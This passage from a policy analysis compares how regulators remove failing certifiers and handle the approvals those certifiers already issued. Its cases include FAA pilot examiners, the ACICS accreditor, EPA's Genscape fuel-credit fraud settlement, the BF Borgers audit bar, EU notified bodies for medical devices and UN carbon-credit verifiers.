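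The test requires prejudice, which is hard to prove because an examiner who works out the charges and answers them well has shown that the missing reasons did no harm. The test also does not settle whether the FAA was right, and no court ever decided whether Wright-Smith had threatened anyone.

The ruling may already be of little use to other examiners. It is not binding precedent, and the court inferred the duty to give usable reasons from a right to appeal that the FAA has since abolished. A court could infer a similar duty from the right to respond, since examiners cannot respond properly to a charge without knowing what it is. But if courts enforce only the procedures the FAA chooses to adopt, the agency can reduce court oversight by adopting fewer procedures.

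### How often the FAA used its power

FAA staff had broad legal power but were not quick to use it. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) found that the office responsible for aircraft certification had ended about 770 designations since 1998, roughly 230 of them for inactivity. Over five years the office had terminated only 15 designees for lack of care or judgment and had removed another 121 by not renewing them.

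Managers and inspectors in several cities told GAO they preferred to wait for a poor performer's renewal date to avoid an appeal. One engineer said removing a representative who had made incorrect approvals took two to three years. An earlier study by the FAA and industry had found that staff feared litigation. The 62 aviation experts GAO surveyed ranked the slow removal of inactive, unqualified or poor designees as the second most serious weakness in oversight, and the difficulty of terminating poor performers as the third.

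The fear of losing in court was largely misplaced, because appeals courts had refused to review the merits of such decisions since at least 1993. Winning a case still takes time, and the FAA's internal process at the time included up to two appeals. FAA officials accepted that staff would keep misunderstanding the process without specific guidance and training.

Standards also varied between offices. One region might remove a medical examiner whose paperwork was consistently 30 days late, while another allowed 60. A manager in one field office considered whether removal would cost the designee income, a factor not in FAA policy. The FAA's power to remove designees at will therefore left some poor performers in place and did not assure others of equal treatment.

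GAO's figures are more than twenty years old, and the FAA may now act more readily. The plaintiffs in the current lawsuit allege "wholesale terminations" since 2021 but give no number in their complaint.

### The 2026 lawsuit

Two former pilot examiners brought the case, according to AVweb's *DPE Class Action Targets FAA Termination Policies*. The amended complaint of May 2026 adds a former engineering representative. The plaintiffs want a federal court in Florida to restore their designations and the right of appeal, and to award damages. They also challenge a 2021 change to the FAA's general hearing rules. They argue that the change excluded designees from protections that the agency had already long refused to apply to them.

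The reasoning in *Lopez* weighs against the plaintiffs' constitutional claim, although the D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind a Florida court. But the plaintiffs allege specific harm to their careers, of a kind the court did not find in Lopez's case. The FAA records "for cause" terminations in its designee system, and the plaintiffs say these permanently exclude people from some examining jobs and count against them if they apply to become FAA inspectors. According to the complaint, an FAA lawyer told the Tenth Circuit in the Wright-Smith case, "I don't think the agency is required to provide any process."

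The plaintiffs also argue that safety suffers if an anonymous complaint can end an examiner's career, because examiners will avoid failing pilots who might complain. This is plausible, and it would add to the commercial pressure to pass applicants, who choose and pay their examiners. The *Amended Class Action Complaint* asserts that failures have fallen and safety problems have risen, but it gives no figures. Examiners also have a reason not to pass too many people, since the FAA singled out Sheble partly for doing so.

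### ACICS and its colleges

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) mainly approved for-profit colleges. American colleges need accreditation from a recognised body before their students can use federal grants and loans, so an accreditor's loss of recognition threatens the income of every college that depends on it.

The Higher Education Act gives accreditors much more protection than aviation law gives designees. If an accreditor falls short, the Secretary of Education must either give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing before restricting or ending recognition, or set a deadline for it to comply, normally within twelve months. Department staff write a report, an advisory committee holds a public meeting, and a senior official decides. The accreditor can appeal to the Secretary and then go to court, where a judge can review both the substance of the decision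 and the procedure.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | Department staff recommend ending recognition; the advisory committee agrees by 10 votes to 3 |
| 22 September 2016 | A senior official ends recognition |
| 12 December 2016 | Secretary John King rejects ACICS's appeal |
| 23 March 2018 | A federal judge sends the decision back to the department |
| 3 April 2018 | Secretary Betsy DeVos restores recognition while the department reconsiders |
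| 21 November 2018 | DeVos continues recognition, with twelve months to correct two remaining failings |
| 2 June 2021 | A senior official ends recognition again |
| 19 August 2022 | Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejects ACICS's appeal |

The failure of large college chains triggered the 2016 action against ACICS. ACICS had accredited many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, which closed in 2015 after investigations into false job-placement figures, and ITT Technical Institute, which closed in September 2016. The evidence against ACICS itself came from a staff review, which found it in breach of 21 recognition criteria, including those on how it monitored colleges and verified their claims about graduates' jobs. The department concluded that ACICS could not correct such extensive problems within twelve months.

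ACICS then accredited about 245 institutions, which enrolled an estimated total of as many as 600,000 students. The law allowed the department to keep the colleges eligible for federal aid for up to 18 months while they looked for another accreditor. The department did so on several conditions, including that the colleges plan how students would finish their courses if a college closed.

The decision failed in court because of a procedural mistake. The department had asked ACICS for more information, received about 36,000 pages, and decided without considering them. Judge Reggie Walton ordered the department to consider them. He did not find that ACICS deserved recognition, and the pages might not have changed the result.

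DeVos, who had taken office under a new president, restored recognition eleven days later. The colleges' 18 months to find another accreditor would have ended in June, but those that had not found one no longer faced that deadline. Colleges that had already moved had spent money and effort on a change that no longer looked necessary.

In the department's reconsideration, a senior official appointed under the new administration found that ACICS met 19 of the 21 disputed criteria. That spring, career staff had drafted an assessment of a separate ACICS application, which found that the accreditor fell short on 57 of 93 criteria. The two reviews covered different applications and evidence, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the outcome depended heavily on who did the review.

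The second removal began with a *USA Today* report in February 2020 that Reagan National University in South Dakota, which ACICS had accredited, appeared to have no students or teachers. The department began an inquiry while DeVos was still in office, which makes it harder to attribute the removal solely to another change of president. In March 2021 the advisory committee voted 11 to 1 to end recognition. By the final decision in 2022, ACICS accredited only 27 colleges, with about 5,000 students. These colleges too had up to 18 months to find another accreditor.

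The fall from about 245 colleges to 27 includes both colleges that changed accreditor and colleges that closed, so it does not measure how many closures the loss of recognition caused. ITT closed before the first decision took effect, after the department had barred it from enrolling new students with federal aid. Education Corporation of America, which ran Virginia College, closed more than 70 campuses with nearly 20,000 students in December 2018, after ACICS had regained its recognition. The company was already in severe financial trouble, another accreditor had turned Virginia College down, and ACICS had just suspended the college's accreditation. Many for-profit colleges were losing students in those years, so a fair estimate of the effect of derecognition would compare ACICS colleges with similar colleges under other accreditors.

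### The case for removal at will

Officials can remove a certifier unfairly even if it has no right to keep its role, so the lack of such a right doesn't show that they should decide without hearing the certifier. The argument for removal at will starts from the claim that a certifier exercises the state's power, which the state may take back. The FAA makes designees acknowledge every year that their designation is "a privilege, not a right". The claim fits a pilot examiner, who issues certificates on the agency's behalf, better than it fits ACICS, an accreditor that makes its own decisions under its own name.

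Supporters of removal at will can also argue that a poor certifier does harm while a procedure is under way. After the court's decision, ACICS could accredit colleges again for more than four years, partly because the department had acted hastily. The FAA uses suspension to limit such harm, which is better than denying a hearing. It can suspend some types of designee during an investigation, and it suspends any designee it has started to terminate. Suspending a large accreditor would be much harder, because its colleges need someone to keep accrediting them.

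GAO's findings also support the premise that demanding procedures discourage officials from acting. But FAA staff hesitated even though the law gave them almost complete discretion and the appeals were internal. They were reluctant partly because they misunderstood the process and partly because it was long. Short deadlines and better training would address both problems without depriving designees of a hearing.

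The last premise is that a mistaken removal does little harm. This is usually true for the public when the person removed is a single examiner. General Aviation News (2025) reports that the United States had 1,122 pilot examiners at the end of fiscal year 2025, and that the busiest 264 gave 52.9% of the tests, or about 0.2% each. The examiner, however, may lose their livelihood. The premise is false for an accreditor with hundreds of colleges, because much of the harm falls on students and staff who have done nothing wrong.

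### The case for formal process

The first argument for formal process is that the regulator may be wrong. Wright-Smith's removal depended on investigators' accounts of conversations that both witnesses later denied under oath. The department judged ACICS without considering thousands of pages it had requested. Neither case proves that the regulator decided wrongly, but in both the regulator had contrary or additional evidence that it did not address openly.

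A hearing must also be able to change the outcome, and the aviation cases provide only modest evidence that it can. A second reviewer gave Lopez six months to show that he could work under closer supervision, because the local office had not been active enough in reviewing his work. Lopez submitted nothing, even after two extensions, and lost the designation. In the other cases, the FAA's reviewers upheld the original decision. Those decisions may have been sound, or the reviewers may have been reluctant to overrule their colleagues.

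The ACICS case gives the least support to the claim that fair procedure protects certifiers from political reversal. The accreditor had every procedural safeguard, yet the department ended, restored and again ended its recognition under three presidents. The court's order even gave the new administration the chance to reverse the first decision. Formal process made each reversal easier to examine, because officials had to publish their reasons and outsiders could compare them with the staff's findings. To prevent reversals, the law would have to limit who can decide, for example by giving the decision to officials with fixed terms, or set criteria that leave less room for judgment.

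The case for fuller procedure is therefore strongest when a certifier has many dependent clients and the evidence is disputed, as with ACICS. An individual examiner whom the FAA can suspend and replace does not need a public hearing and years of litigation. But the FAA could, with very little effort, give every examiner the investigation report and a reply from someone outside the local office. In Sheble's case the report already existed, and in Wright-Smith's the agency disclosed it only after she went to court.

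## Certificates already issued when the certifier is removed

When the FAA removes an examiner who skips parts of the test, the pilots that examiner passed still hold their certificates. Any regulator that removes a certifier for bad work has to decide whether to leave the certifier's earlier approvals valid, void them, or check them again.

If a removed certifier's certificates stay valid, their holders lose nothing and the public bears the risk that some are wrong. If the regulator voids them, the holders bear the loss, including those who deserved their certificates and had no reason to distrust the certifier. If the regulator rechecks them, its staff must do the work and the holders must spend time and money, but only those who fail lose their certificates.

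A regulator can also try to make the certifier pay, as the EPA did with Genscape, an auditor that had approved more than 71 million fraudulent fuel credits. The EPA settled for about a third of what it had demanded.

### What a fuel credit is

The credits in the EPA's fuel programme are called Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs). Each is a 38-digit code for one gallon of renewable fuel (Neeley, 2017, *RIN Auditor Hit*). A refiner can blend renewable fuel into its own products or buy RINs from someone else. It meets its obligation for the year by "retiring" enough RINs, after which nobody can use them again.

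Companies can buy RINs without the fuel, so a dishonest producer can make money without producing any fuel. The type of RIN in the Genscape case sold for an average of 68 cents in 2013 and 56 cents in 2014. Some fraudsters built sham fuel plants.

The original rule was "buyer beware". A refiner that used a fake credit had broken the law even if the seller had deceived it, and it had to replace the fake credit with a valid one. After several frauds, refiners began auditing producers themselves, which was expensive, or bought only from large, well-known producers. Small producers found it hard to sell their credits.

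### What the audits promised buyers

The EPA proposed its system of approved audits in February 2013 and adopted it in July 2014. Before marking credits as verified, the auditor checks that the producer is using eligible raw material, making the fuel it claims and selling it for a permitted use. The system is voluntary, and the EPA hoped it would make refiners willing to buy from small producers again.

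In the permanent programme, which began in 2015, the buyer of a verified credit can use the defence against civil penalties only if it shows that it did not know or have reason to know that the credit was invalid, did not cause the fault, and had no financial interest in the producer. Someone must also have told the EPA within five business days of discovering the problem.

Someone must still replace the missing fuel, even when there is a defence against penalties. The producer always has the first duty to supply a valid credit, but a fraudulent producer may be bankrupt or in prison. In 2013 and 2014, EPA tried two ways of assigning the duty, Option A and Option B, before settling on one close to Option B.

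| Type of credit | Who must replace it if the producer does not | Defence against penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Unaudited | The buyer | No |
| Option A, 2013–2014 | The auditor, normally up to 2% of the credits it has verified over five years | Yes |
| Option B, 2013–2014 | The buyer, beyond an exemption of 2% of its yearly obligation | Yes |
| Permanent programme, from 2015 | The buyer, with the 2% exemption applying only until 2016 | Yes |

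Option A protected buyers best, but it capped the auditor's liability. If a fraud deceived a careful auditor, the auditor would replace only a small fraction of the credits and buyers would replace none, so most of the missing fuel would never be made up. The cap did not apply if the auditor was negligent, made an error or did not fully carry out its audit plan.

Four auditors registered informally to offer Option A, but only one used it. Auditors had to prove that they could replace bad credits immediately, up to the limit of their liability, and most found this too expensive. The one that went ahead must have been Genscape, since it was verifying Option A credits at the time. It told the EPA that it had the "sound financial backing" of its owner, Daily Mail and General Trust, a British company with annual revenue of $2.5 billion.

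The EPA dropped Option A after 2014, mainly because of its cost. Refiners argued that they should never have to replace credits because of someone else's wrongdoing. The EPA disagreed, reasoning that buyers who might have to pay would watch auditors closely. That works only if buyers can tell a good auditor from a bad one, which the EPA itself had failed to do with Genscape.

### How Genscape came to verify fake credits

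Genscape's client was Gen-X Energy Group, which claimed to make renewable diesel from food waste at a plant in Washington state. A subsidiary, Southern Resources and Commodities (SRAC), made the same claim about a plant in Georgia. In fact, conspirators bought the finished product and sold it back to the companies as raw material, and the companies generated new credits each time. The companies also generated credits for fuel that was never made.

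Genscape found strong signs of this. According to the EPA's decision on the case, filed in the Sixth Circuit's *Genscape, Inc. v. EPA* (2019), Genscape noticed odd patterns in the trucks entering and leaving the Georgia plant in late 2013. Its staff saw delivery trucks drive to a nearby pawn shop and return without unloading. They found no equipment for storing or handling grease at the address of one supposed supplier, and a vehicle "aggressively followed" one of the auditors.

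Genscape then opened a formal investigation, which ran into April 2014. One supplier refused to cooperate. That supplier and one of the plant's two customers shared a registered agent, a disbarred lawyer who had spent 78 months in prison for financial fraud. The plant's records showed trucks completing trips impossibly fast.

On 10 April 2014 Genscape notified Gen-X that credits from the previous November and December might be invalid, and sent the EPA a copy of its findings. It then set conditions for resuming its audits. The plant had to add red dye to its finished fuel so that any fuel reused as raw material would be easy to spot. But Genscape did not enforce the dye procedure or finish installing the cameras it had planned. In May Genscape's field manager reported that the plant was in disarray and that he distrusted its staff.

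Genscape nevertheless verified all the credits in September 2014. Earlier that month, the EPA had approved Genscape's audit plan and allowed the company to formally verify any credits from the trial period that it judged valid. The EPA had received Genscape's findings five months earlier. Genscape was responsible for verifying the credits, but the EPA had a good opportunity to question them before giving that permission.

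### From verification to settlement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Genscape formally verifies the credits, including 71.4 million under Option A |
| November 2015 | Gen-X's president, Scott Johnson, pleads guilty to fraudulently generating at least 72 million credits |
| 4 January 2017 | The EPA announces that it intends to revoke Genscape's registration and have it replace about 68 million credits |
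| April 2017 | Genscape retires about 1.4 million valid credits, roughly 2% of the total, while reserving its rights |
| 31 May 2019 | The EPA revokes Genscape's registration and audit plan, and orders it to replace another 69.2 million credits within 60 days |
| 26 July 2019 | Genscape asks a federal appeals court to review the decision |
| 18 May 2022 | Under a settlement, the EPA reduces the order to 24 million credits over 48 months |
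| About May 2026 | Deadline for the last of the 24 million |

Companies went on using the credits after Johnson pleaded guilty in 2015. The number used to meet their obligations rose from 68.0 million by October 2016 to 70.6 million by March 2019. According to *Genscape's ability to verify RINs under RFS may be revoked* (Kotrba, 2017), a buyer that met the conditions of the defence could still trade or use an invalid Option A credit. The EPA had therefore chosen to let buyers keep using these certificates even after a court had heard that they were fraudulent.

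The EPA needed evidence about the producer before voiding credits from Genscape's other clients, and its loss of confidence in the auditor was not enough. By 2019 it also considered about 28 million Option A credits from another Genscape client, Triton Energy, invalid, but its decision that year did not require Genscape to replace them.

Genscape challenged only the order to replace the credits, not the loss of its registration, according to EPA's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Clean Air Act Citizen Suit* (2022). This suggests that the cost of replacing them worried it more than losing the right to audit. Neeley's colleague Brian Milne had estimated that cost at around $68 million, at the January 2017 price of about $1 a credit.

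### Genscape's defence

Genscape said it had helped uncover the fraud and was one of its victims. Susan Olson, who ran its biofuels business, told Kotrba that the company had given the EPA its full investigation and assisted the grand jury inquiries. She thought an audit based only on paperwork would have missed the warning signs, so the case showed that the audit programme worked. She also said that replacing nearly 68 million credits would "far exceed the magnitude of the conduct alleged".

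In its reply to the EPA, Genscape also argued that verifying the credits had been reasonable because Johnson had cooperated and sworn that his company was following the rules, and Gen-X had hired reputable lawyers. The EPA answered that "any criminal can hire reputable legal counsel". It gave more weight to the missing storage tanks, the impossible journey times and the field manager's report.

Genscape had failed to complete several checks in its own audit plan, including tracing the grease to its source and confirming what happened to the fuel. The EPA's main legal argument was that, under the rules, this failure was enough to remove the cap on Genscape's liability, whether or not Genscape had acted reasonably. The EPA also thought the evidence showed negligence, but said it did not need to prove this.

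Genscape's defence is persuasive for the period up to April 2014, when it investigated its own client and reported what it found. The defence is weak for September because Genscape verified every credit even though it had called its findings inconclusive and had not resolved its doubts about where the plant's grease came from.

The case may still discourage other auditors from looking closely. Most of the EPA's evidence of negligence came from Genscape's files, and an auditor that asked fewer questions would have left fewer incriminating records. The EPA could still have removed the cap for such an auditor, because it too would have broken its audit plan, but the EPA would have had more difficulty catching it. The EPA could reduce this risk by charging auditors less if they promptly report a problem and refuse to verify the credits.

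Genscape also complained that it had not had a full hearing. The EPA replied that Genscape had received notice and three meetings, had submitted about 88 gigabytes of evidence, and could go to court. The court never ruled on these arguments, and the EPA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains no admission of fault by either side.

### Who paid for the fake credits

The 24 million credits in the settlement are 34.7% of the 69.2 million that the EPA had ordered Genscape to replace. Adding the 1.4 million that Genscape retired in 2017 gives about 25.4 million, or 36% of the 70.6 million fake credits that companies had used. That left about 45.2 million without a replacement.

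If Genscape had won on the cap, it would have owed nothing beyond its 2017 payment of roughly 2%. The settlement falls between the two sides' positions, but much closer to Genscape's. Inability to pay is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because the EPA said in 2019 that it was confident Genscape could afford to replace everything. Both sides said they wanted to avoid long and expensive litigation.

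The replacements also came late. Genscape had to retire at least six million credits a year for four years. If it kept to the minimum schedule, the replacements came 9.5 to 12.5 years after November 2013, when Genscape first investigated the fraud. The revocation came nearly five years after Genscape verified the credits, and the revised order came three years after the revocation.

A late replacement has some value. When Genscape retires a valid credit, no refiner can use it, so refiners as a group need one more. That can lead producers to make an extra gallon of fuel, years after the missing one should have been made.

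Refiners that had bought the fake credits did not have to replace them if they met the conditions of the defence. Gen-X and SRAC should have replaced the credits first, but they ignored the EPA's notice. Genscape's share of the cost probably fell at least partly on Daily Mail and General Trust, which owned Genscape when it approved the credits. That company had sold Genscape by the time of the settlement but had agreed to indemnify the buyer.

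The rest of the loss fell on the public and on honest producers, who had no part in the dispute. The public got less renewable fuel than the credits represented, and the producers lost sales because refiners used fake credits instead of buying real ones. At average 2013 and 2014 prices, 45.2 million credits were worth about $25 million to $31 million.

The EPA could have avoided most of this loss by making the refiners replace the credits, since more of them could share the cost and they already had to meet EPA requirements every year. But the agency had promised buyers of Option A credits that they would not carry that risk, and breaking the promise would have given refiners a reason to avoid small producers again.

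Genscape has since left the fuel-auditing business, according to EPA.

### Pilots who had to take the test again

The FAA usually has a better option than the EPA had, because a pilot can take the test again. The law lets the FAA re-examine anyone who holds a pilot certificate, and AOPA reports that the FAA's re-examination requests are generally upheld if it can show a "reasonable basis". The FAA does not have to prove that any particular pilot is unsafe.

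In July 2020 the FAA decided to retest pilots whom Michael Puehler of Cincinnati had passed between October 2008 and December 2019. Puehler had tested pilots first as an FAA employee and later as a private examiner, according to General Aviation News. The failure was therefore partly the government's. The FAA did not say how many pilots were affected, but AVweb's *Pilots Facing Retests After Incompetent Examiner Revealed* said there could be hundreds.

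A second case, in December 2022, concerned Donald Lee, an examiner in Alaska. The FAA doubted his tests for instrument flying, which pilots need when they cannot see where they are going, and for teaching it. FLYING's *FAA Notifies Dozens of Pilots That They Must Be Reexamined* reports that about 140 pilots were affected, while AVweb's *FAA Invalidates 140 Checkrides In Alaska* reports 140 tests. These could be different totals, since one pilot may take several tests. In a third case, more than 300 pilots tested by Mark George in the north-eastern United States had to be retested, according to AOPA's *FAA demands retest of pilots after discovering improper examinations*.

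The FAA initially left the Alaskan pilots' certificates valid, despite AVweb's headline. Under the procedure in the FAA's *Reexamination of Airmen Tested by Donald R. Lee* (2022), each pilot received a letter and had ten business days to arrange a retest with an FAA inspector. The retest would normally take place within 15 days of the letter's arrival. A pilot who needed longer to practise could hand in the certificate and stop flying for up to 30 days, with a possible extension.

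Pilots who failed could try once more or give up the certificate or rating. After a second failure, the FAA would begin revoking it unless the pilot surrendered it. If a pilot did not respond within 30 days, the FAA would move to suspend the certificate or rating.

The FAA's *Reexamination of Airmen Tested by Michael A. Puehler* (2020) exempted some pilots from retesting because they had since passed a more advanced test with another examiner. For example, a private pilot who had later qualified as a commercial pilot was exempt. The second examiner had already provided independent evidence of the pilot's skill, so a retest was unnecessary.

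The FAA charges nothing for the retest, but pilots must pay for their own preparation, and those living abroad must also pay to travel to the United States. Lost income may cost working pilots more. AVweb notes that most Alaskan airlines require a current instrument rating, so a pilot who had to hand in the certificate might be unable to work.

A retest measures whether a pilot can meet today's standard. The result is useful evidence about safety, which is what matters when the FAA decides who may keep flying, but poor evidence about whether the original examiner did the job properly. A pilot whom Puehler passed too easily in 2008 might have become highly competent by 2020, while one who had passed a proper test might have lost the skill.

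### Companies that needed new audits

On 3 May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) permanently barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from auditing companies that report to the SEC. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 such companies had relied on the firm's audits and reviews in more than 1,500 SEC filings. The SEC found that the firm's work for at least three-quarters of those filings did not meet auditing standards. In some cases, staff had copied an earlier year's working papers and changed the dates.

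SEC staff said on the day of the order that companies did not have to amend past filings solely because of it, though they should consider whether those filings contained errors. But companies could no longer include BF Borgers audit reports in new filings. If a company's next annual report covered a year that BF Borgers had audited, another firm had to audit that year again.

The bar on BF Borgers took effect at once. Many small companies had a quarterly report due on 15 May, which left them 12 days to find a new firm and have it review their figures. They could claim the usual extension of five days for a quarterly report, or 15 for an annual one, but these extensions are meant for ordinary delays and are short for a company whose new auditor has to start from the beginning. BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties, but the companies still had to pay their new auditors.

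The immediate bar protected investors from further bad audits, but it also burdened companies whose accounts were accurate, including any that had been adequately audited. The FAA's retests similarly burdened competent pilots. In both cases the regulator could not tell from the certificate alone which holders deserved it.

### Approvals that cannot be checked again

| | Fuel credits | Pilots | Company accounts |
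|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Genscape | Puehler, Lee and George | BF Borgers |
| Number affected | 70.6 million used credits | Possibly hundreds, about 140, and more than 300 | 369 companies |
| Time allowed | 60 days at first, then 48 months | Ten business days to respond, normally 15 days to retest | No general transition period |
| Remedy | The auditor replaces 36% | A new test for most pilots | A new audit of years that appear in later filings |
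| Who bears the direct cost | Genscape and its former owner, then the public and honest producers | Pilots and the FAA | The companies |

A pilot and a company's books still exist after the certifier is removed, so someone else can examine them, but a fuel credit records a past event. A new auditor could visit the Georgia plant, but might learn little about whether a given gallon existed in November 2013. Even if the auditor proved it did not, the refiner had already used the credit to meet that year's obligation, so the EPA could only demand something of equal value later.

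A regulator can correct only some of the effects of most certificates. Retesting a pilot protects future passengers, but not those who have already flown with an unsafe pilot. A new audit can correct a company's accounts but cannot undo a share purchase that relied on the old figures. Similarly, a regulator could have a released AI model retested but could not recall every copy people had downloaded.

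A regulator can still cancel a fake credit that nobody has used, but fewer remain unused as time passes. By October 2016, three months before the EPA announced action against Genscape, companies had used about 95% of the credits for which Genscape was potentially responsible. If the EPA had blocked the suspicious credits soon after Genscape reported them in April 2014, it might have caught more of them before companies used them. Blocking them would have hurt buyers if the suspicions had proved wrong, but a temporary hold would have been easier to reverse than the use of a fake credit.

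When approvals can be rechecked, the regulator mainly needs enough examiners and a deadline that holders can meet. When the approvals will be used up, the regulator has to make sure, before the certifier starts work, that someone will be able to pay for mistakes. The EPA did this by requiring Option A auditors to guarantee replacement credits. The requirement deterred all but one of the interested auditors, and the EPA still settled with that auditor for about a third of what it had demanded.

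## Fallback capacity: who certifies when the certifier is gone

The FAA had inspectors who could give tests, so it was able to retest pilots whose examiners had passed them improperly. A regulator without such staff has to find someone else to do a certifier's work before it can safely remove the certifier. This fallback capacity can come from the agency itself, from rival certifiers, or from extra time during which existing certificates stay valid. Extra time doesn't produce new certifications, so it helps only if the agency or the rivals use it to build capacity.

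The FAA had enough inspectors to take over Boeing's final checks, while state agencies could not replace the Joint Commission at short notice. The European Union has no public body that could take over certifying medical devices. National authorities do not approve devices before sale, as the European Commission (2012) explained when it proposed the current law. If a notified body stops work, its clients must find another or wait.

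### Tighter checks after the breast-implant fraud

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone, although it had told its notified body that it used medical-grade gel. Up to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), the fraud went undetected until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance.

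In February 2012 the Commission proposed that member states re-examine their notified bodies. By the end of the year, nearly all the countries with bodies that assessed high-risk devices had done so, and at least eight had ordered corrections or narrowed what a body could certify. From February 2013, joint teams from the Commission and several countries also audited notified bodies. By May 2014 they had covered 22 of the 23 countries with notified bodies. The teams found breaches in every audit, usually between five and twenty, and major ones in about half the countries. Common faults included poor evidence that staff were qualified and superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical data. Of 22 bodies audited in the first year, only five had ever inspected a manufacturer unannounced.

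The authorities seldom removed a body outright. In serious cases they suspended it or narrowed its scope, and sometimes also required a reassessment of all its certificates. The Commission reported one complete removal, one body that had asked to give up its authorisation, and several others that stopped work in 2013 before anyone had announced a joint audit of them. *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013) reported that at least five bodies received sanctions after twelve joint audits, and three lost their authorisation under the main medical device directive. The two accounts may be compatible, since a body could lose its authorisation under one directive and keep it under another.

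Sanctions explain only part of the decline in notified bodies. Europe had around 80 for medical devices in 2012. The number authorised under the main directive fell from 73 to 63 in one year, according to Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015). The director of Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, attributed the general fall to stricter regulation and the greater expertise now required. Some of its members had merged or withdrawn their services.

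### The shortage under the 2017 regulation

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required every notified body to obtain a new authorisation. Only 18 had one in 2020, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025). The regulation also applied stricter requirements to devices already on sale, so manufacturers needed new certificates for existing products when few bodies could issue them.

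Authorising a notified body took 1,041 days on average, or nearly three years, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). One of the slowest steps was checking on site that the applicant had corrected its faults, which took a median of 245 days. Another was waiting for the national authority to decide after the joint assessment team gave its opinion on those corrections, which took a median of 197 days. The process has become faster, and the latest successful applicant needed 745 days.

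New entrants did little to relieve the shortage. By October 2025 the EU had authorised 51 bodies, only six of which had not been notified bodies under the old directives. A regulator that removes a certifier may therefore wait years for newcomers to fill the gap. The same could apply under other laws that rely on notified bodies, such as the EU's AI Act.

In November 2022, more than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024, according to McCarty's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022). The table combines Team-NB's figures, including those in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), with application and certificate totals from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

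| Date | Authorised bodies that year | Applications so far | Certificates issued so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between the last two columns does not measure the queue. By February 2026, 9,724 of the applications were for changes to certificates that manufacturers already held, and notified bodies had refused another 989. One application can also lead to several certificates. Total applications fell slightly in the last row because a few bodies changed how they counted.

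Even so, the original deadline was unrealistic. Notified bodies issued about 3,600 certificates in the year to October 2023. At that rate, 17,000 would have taken nearly five years, and manufacturers had little more than two. The actual workload may have been smaller, because manufacturers could drop products or combine certificates, or larger, because only about half of the new certificates issued by early 2026 were first-time ones.

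### What the extra time achieved

The EU responded by repeatedly moving its deadlines. It had already postponed the start of the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it gave existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk and subject to conditions. In 2022 and again in 2024, it extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood, and the last deadline is now the end of 2029. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called the extensions "only a short-term solution" that could not solve the underlying problems.

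The extensions gave notified bodies time to expand. The Commission's evaluation found that their capacity for medical devices had become comparable to their capacity under the old directives. Lack of resources now accounts for few refusals. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's latest survey, it made up 30 of the 524 reasons notified bodies gave for turning applications down. They most often said that the device was outside their authorised scope or that the application was incomplete.

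Certification is still slow, partly because manufacturers send in incomplete submissions, which authorising more notified bodies would not fix. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months after signing a contract to certify a manufacturer's quality system, and often longer if they must also assess a product. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

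The extensions avoided shortages by keeping some devices on sale under the rules that the EU had decided to replace. Some can stay on sale until the end of 2028, eighteen years after French regulators withdrew the PIP implants. This puts patients at risk if the old assessments were poor, though many of the devices may be sound.

Capacity that meets ordinary demand may also be too small for an emergency. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that notified bodies cut staff in 2025 because they had less work. Cutting staff makes sense for a business, but if one body lost its authorisation, its rivals would need spare staff to take on its clients.

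Certificates were also concentrated in a few bodies, at least under the old directives. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2019* (2025) covers 23 bodies with a total of 18,082 certificates. Twelve bodies held no more than 275 each and six held between 350 and 1,000, so the other five must have held at least 48% of the total, an average of about 1,750 each. If a body of that size closed today, the whole sector would need three to four months to issue as many certificates, at its rate in the year to February 2026. Rivals could probably absorb this work over a year or two, but not in a few weeks.

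Rival certifiers would also need authorisation for the relevant types of device. The Commission found that fewer bodies cover highly complex products, such as active implants, than cover simpler ones. A body that wants to add a type of device must repeat the whole authorisation process, and only three of nine such requests had been completed by the time of the evaluation. The total number of rivals can overstate how many could replace a specialist.

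### Suspending the largest carbon verifiers

In Europe the shortage arose because every certifier had to requalify. The United Nations risked a shortage more directly by suspending three large carbon verifiers within sixteen months, two of which had each handled nearly half of their market.

Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects that reduced emissions in developing countries earned tradable credits. Private verifiers checked a project's design before the CDM's Executive Board registered it, and checked its emission cuts before the board issued credits. SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009) reports that DNV, a Norwegian company, had checked the designs of close to half of all registered projects. Another verifier, SGS, had checked almost half of the emission cuts, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009).

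| Verifier | Suspended | Main grounds | End of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 28 November 2008 | Weak internal audits and poor records of expert involvement | February 2009 |
| SGS | 11 September 2009 | Ineffective internal reviews and poor evidence of staff competence | By 4 December 2009 |
| TÜV SÜD | 26 March 2010 | Approving projects despite its own doubts, and low experience requirements for staff | Six months allowed for corrections |

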